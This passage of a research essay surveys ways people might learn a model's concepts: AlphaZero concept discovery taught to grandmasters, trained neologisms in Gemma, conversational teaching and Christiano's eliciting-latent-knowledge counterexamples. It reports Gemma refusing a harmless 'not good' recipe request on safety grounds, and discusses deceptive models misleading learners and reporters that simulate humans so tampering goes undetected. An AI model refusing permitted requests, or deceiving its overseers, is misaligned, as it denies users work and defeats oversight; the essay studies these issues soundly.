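Changing the prior involves the same choice. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests measuring description length with a model that predicts what people find easy to understand. This would shorten the descriptions of human concepts and help with the selection limit, but it would lengthen the descriptions of machine concepts and make those concepts easier to miss. The paper warns that even a small error in such a prior can do great damage under heavy optimisation. In its tests, maximising coherence for many rounds sometimes produced text that seemed unnatural to people.

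It is also hard to know how much framing is enough. Farquhar and colleagues compared three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA. One asked whether an answer was true, one added instructions to read the question literally and avoid common myths, and one attributed these instructions to a professor. The longer prompts gave better accuracy with Chinchilla, but measuring this improvement required gold labels. Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to think any of the prompts was the best way to elicit the model's knowledge.

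The conflict is weaker for questions about outcomes. "Will this patient respond to the drug?" is precise in human terms, but it doesn't specify which distinctions between kinds of tissue the model should use. Labels from past patients would support the unnamed distinction instead of excluding it, because that distinction predicts their responses. This works only if people have observed the outcome in some cases.

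## Learning a model's concepts in order to ask new questions

Asking about outcomes lets people benefit from a distinction they cannot name, but it teaches them nothing about the distinction itself. The last premise of the argument for a ceiling is that people have no other way to get knowledge out of the model. If people can learn some of a model's concepts, this premise is false, and they can then ask questions that nobody could ask before. The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts comes from chess.

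### Concepts from a chess program's own choices

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports many familiar human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

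AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it settled on with continuations it had rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the choice. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, much as CCS does with truth. They then looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

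v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so the actual computation presumably requires a margin. The inequality is reversed if the plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

The program's own search provides both halves of each contrast pair, so unlike in CCS, nobody has to write the pairs or know what the concept is. People still decide to look for directions rather than more complicated patterns, and to explain each plan by a single concept.

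The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, reports a test using concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the vectors satisfied the constraints 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for features computed by Stockfish, another chess program.

To find concepts near the limit of AlphaZero's ability, the researchers used only positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move.

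### What the filters removed

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that seemed new to people and possible to teach.

To look for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions among the activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' spanned 7,857. The raw positions from the grandmasters' games were no less varied (730 directions, compared with 728 for AlphaZero's), so the difference arose inside the network. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. But this test only compares games, so a plan that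 grandmasters understand could still be scored as new if it rarely arises against human opponents.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers chose a student that didn't know it. This was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

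The rule for choosing a student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, which left about 17 in every 1,000. The 97.6% depends on which students were available, so it does not measure how many concepts are impossible to teach. But the filter would have discarded any concept that could not be taught through examples before a person saw it. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many they cannot learn. The preprint also warns that teaching a program may be inherently different from teaching people, so some of the surviving concepts may be learnable only by another program.

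### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

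| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Because puzzles come in whole numbers, eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. This makes the gain at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still reasonable evidence that scores rose.

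It is less clear why the scores rose. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters, and they made a comparison with random positions only for the AI student. After seeing a dozen counterintuitive moves, the players may simply have started looking for more. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think it matters less for players of this strength, who look for such moves anyway. A better test would have some grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions before they try the final puzzles. But the scoring may also understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

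On one concept, a player improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one practice puzzle for this concept, the natural move is to bring a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, which provokes a black pawn into advancing, and then retreats it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn that protects White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what these two plans have in common. If the improvement was real, the player learned to use a concept that nobody could state.

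Any strong player would recognize the parts of these plans, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their results may be better evidence about the cost limit than about the coverage limit.

Another concept involved valuing space over lost material and king safety. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different one afterwards. The preprint suggests that this concept may be inherently difficult or take more examples to learn.

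The study nevertheless describes a way for people to learn from a model through examples chosen with the help of its activations, rather than through its answers to human questions. Chess is a favourable case because the learners were among the best players in the world and anyone can check a plan by playing it out. In the invented drug case, biologists could study pairs of tissue samples that the model distinguishes and textbooks do not, but they would need patients to check what they had learned.

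### Words for machine concepts

A concept vector lets researchers refer to a concept before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues want to coin words for machine concepts. A new word would serve the same purpose, and it could also be combined with existing words, as "house" is in "houseboat". People would also be less likely to assume that they already know the concept. For example, researchers once found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded them that the neuron's version of sentiment probably differs from ours.

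Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the proposal also requires that a learner be able to understand the concept with help, even if not alone. A word for something far beyond human understanding would therefore fail.

In a first attempt to create a word for a machine concept, researchers trained one to mean a response that Google's Gemma model rates as good. They had Gemma answer each instruction several times and score its own answers, then trained it to associate the new word with the high-scoring ones. When prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma's average score for them was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The difference is small partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.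 People can therefore learn something about Gemma's standard from the word, though nothing here seems hard to express in English.

### Asking a model what a new word means

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on more concepts and added a way to find out what a word means to the model. The method has three steps:

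1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Train only its embedding (the list of numbers the network receives when it reads the token), so that "Give me a [new word] answer" produces answers with some chosen property. All other parameters stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.
2. Ask the model to describe the new word or list synonyms for it.
3. Put the description or synonym in the prompt in place of the word, and check whether the same property appears.

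The model was a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. For the longer descriptions, a stronger model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction. The figures below show what percentage of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each prompt reproduced.

| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
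| One sentence long | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven properties | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The word for frequent use of "like" worked fully, but its description reproduced only a third of the effect, so a model can respond to a word without being able to describe it well. A description can also produce the right score without stating the right concept, which is a weakness of the check. The description for wrong answers called for Gemma to reply with random strings, misspellings or a refusal to engage. Such replies score as very wrong, but incorrect answers are usually coherent.

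### The word "lack"

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Replacing the new word with "Give me a lack answer" in a prompt reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. It also shortened the answers of a version of Gemini that had never seen the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

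Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models in a way people would not expect from its meaning. But a person asked for a "lack answer" might guess that something should be missing, so the human and machine meanings of "lack" may be closer than the term implies. Gemma also offered "record" as a synonym for the one-sentence word, but it had no effect in a later test.

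If a model explained one of its concepts as "lack", people could easily misunderstand it. An ordinary word in a question may also suggest something to the model that the questioner did not intend.

### A word for answers that a stronger model finds more probable

Another experiment comes closer to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for "likely" answers. An answer counted as likely if Gemini gave it a log-probability at least 0.03 nats per byte higher than that of a reference answer. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) If both answers are 1,000 bytes long, the likely one is at least e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as probable. A reader could hardly tell which of two good answers meets this condition.

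With the new trained word, 66.7% of Gemma's answers were likely in this sense, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the property was shortness, which is easy to recognise, the examples worked better than the word (92.2% versus 73.6%).

The word for "likely" might partly mean "short", because 62.8% of the answers produced with it were short. But with a prompt that combined the words for all three properties, 67.2% of answers were likely and only 38.8% were short, so at least 28% were likely without being short. With a prompt for numbers and likelihood but not brevity, the share of likely answers fell to 24.4%, still above the 10.9% achieved with examples. The word seems to convey something beyond length, but not reliably.

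The experiment shows that a small model can follow such a word, but not that people understand it. The researchers also defined the property themselves, in one sentence, before training the word. To train a word for a machine concept that nobody has thought of, researchers would first have to find the concept, perhaps with a method like the one used on AlphaZero, and then collect examples of it.

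In the drug case, one could train a word on tissue samples that the model's unnamed distinction groups together. The activations already show which samples belong to the group, but the word would let users ask whether such tissue is more common after an infection, or whether it responds to another drug. A label-free method could try to answer these new questions as it would any others. The word would have to work in sentences unlike those used to train it, and the mixed results for "likely" suggest that this is not guaranteed.

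### Teaching by conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having language models teach people the models' own concepts in conversation. The model would track what a learner knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations over many turns. In a hypothetical example, a conversational version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then designs puzzles to introduce a concept called "super_chess_37". The paper reports no experiments.

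They suggest measuring understanding by asking the learner to predict whether the concept applies to new cases, then comparing those predictions with the model's classifications. This works even if nobody can define the concept, but the score can overstate how much the learner has learned. Suppose the unnamed distinction in the drug case agrees with textbook inflammation on 70 of 100 tissue samples. A biologist who has learned nothing and just judges whether each sample is inflamed scores 70%. A biologist who gets 85 right may therefore have learned to classify only half of the 30 samples where the two concepts differ. It would be better to score those 30 separately.

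If nobody can query the model's verdicts, Kim and colleagues would look at results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

They point out that models often don't know why they behave as they do, so a model may also be a poor teacher of its own concepts. A deceptive model might mislead the learner, and they think directly inspecting a model's internals works better for high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two methods by having the model explain itself while researchers alter its internals. A dishonest model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see.

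Testing with people is expensive, and no two conversations are alike, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners during development. The "lack" result shows a risk that one model could learn from another's explanation and pass the prediction test even though the explanation would mean nothing to a person.

### Whether people can learn fast enough

Christiano and colleagues considered teaching people new concepts for a different reason, which was to create training cases that would expose a human simulator. If AI assistants helped people do science, they could recognise subtler forms of tampering and label them correctly. A reporter that simulated a less informed person would get those cases wrong. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the assistants are safe to train and report their findings honestly.

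Their counterexample is that there is no reason to expect people and the predictor to need the same effort to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments to a network's parameters during training, while people learn through experiments and arguments. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

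Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor. Within that limit, people might never learn some fact about transistors that the predictor relies on. A reporter that simulated even the best-informed person would then miss any tampering that exploited this fact.

The AlphaZero study provides a partial answer. The student learned from examples with far less training than it would have needed through self-play, so learning from a model can take much less work than discovering the same thing independently. However, the student was an earlier version of the same network, and the people made only partial progress on 13 concepts. If training gave a model 10,000 useful new concepts and specialists could learn 100 a year, they would need a century to learn them all from that one model.

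The next strategy Christiano and colleagues consider has people adopt the best available Bayes net instead of discovering it through science. It relies on a speculative technique called imitative generalization:

1. Consider many possible changes to the human Bayes net.
2. Train a function that predicts what forecasts people, with help from AI assistants, would make after each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, and have people adopt it.

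This would use efficient machine search to find new ideas and leave people to apply them. The hope is that the search would add a better account of transistors, for example, without changing the concepts "diamond" and "robber".

In the counterexample, the best net discards the familiar concepts. People who adopted that net could predict the video from the vault extremely well, but could not use the net to work out whether the diamond was still there. Doctors could have the same problem if they described patients only in a model's terms. They might predict every test result correctly without knowing which patients were in pain. The new concepts are useful for questions about pain only if somebody can connect them to pain, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

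Christiano and colleagues do not think this leaves people stuck. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code to study, people might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. The correct match might be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they want to be able to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any Bayes net.

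Neither counterexample shows that people cannot learn from a stronger model. But even if people learn concepts that let them ask new questions, the gap between their concepts and the model's can still grow each year.

### Choosing which concepts to learn

If people can learn only a small share of a model's concepts, somebody has to choose which ones. This was fairly easy in chess, because winning means the same thing for people and AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues could treat a concept as useful if it helped a student find AlphaZero's moves.

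Even in chess, the two standards differ somewhat. According to the preprint, AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and has no reason to win quickly. Human players get tired, run short of time and hope their opponents will make mistakes, so they often choose a simpler move that is slightly worse in theory. A concept that helps AlphaZero may therefore not be worth months of a person's study.

Most subjects have no agreed score like winning. People could extend the completeness test to rank a model's concepts by how much adding each one to their own list improves predictions of the model's output. In the world with eight states, the bit c would rank first because adding it makes Y fully predictable. But the ranking depends on Y, which people have to choose. A doctor who cares about side effects and a company that cares about how many patients respond could learn quite different concepts from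 the same model.

A model could also suggest outcomes that people haven't considered. People would then have to judge whether an outcome matters before they fully understand it, perhaps by trusting the model. Kim and colleagues leave people to choose what to pursue based on their own scientific interests and purposes. They also note that a machine concept is often partly human. Gemma's concept of a good response, for example, depends on how people trained it and how they worded the request for a score.
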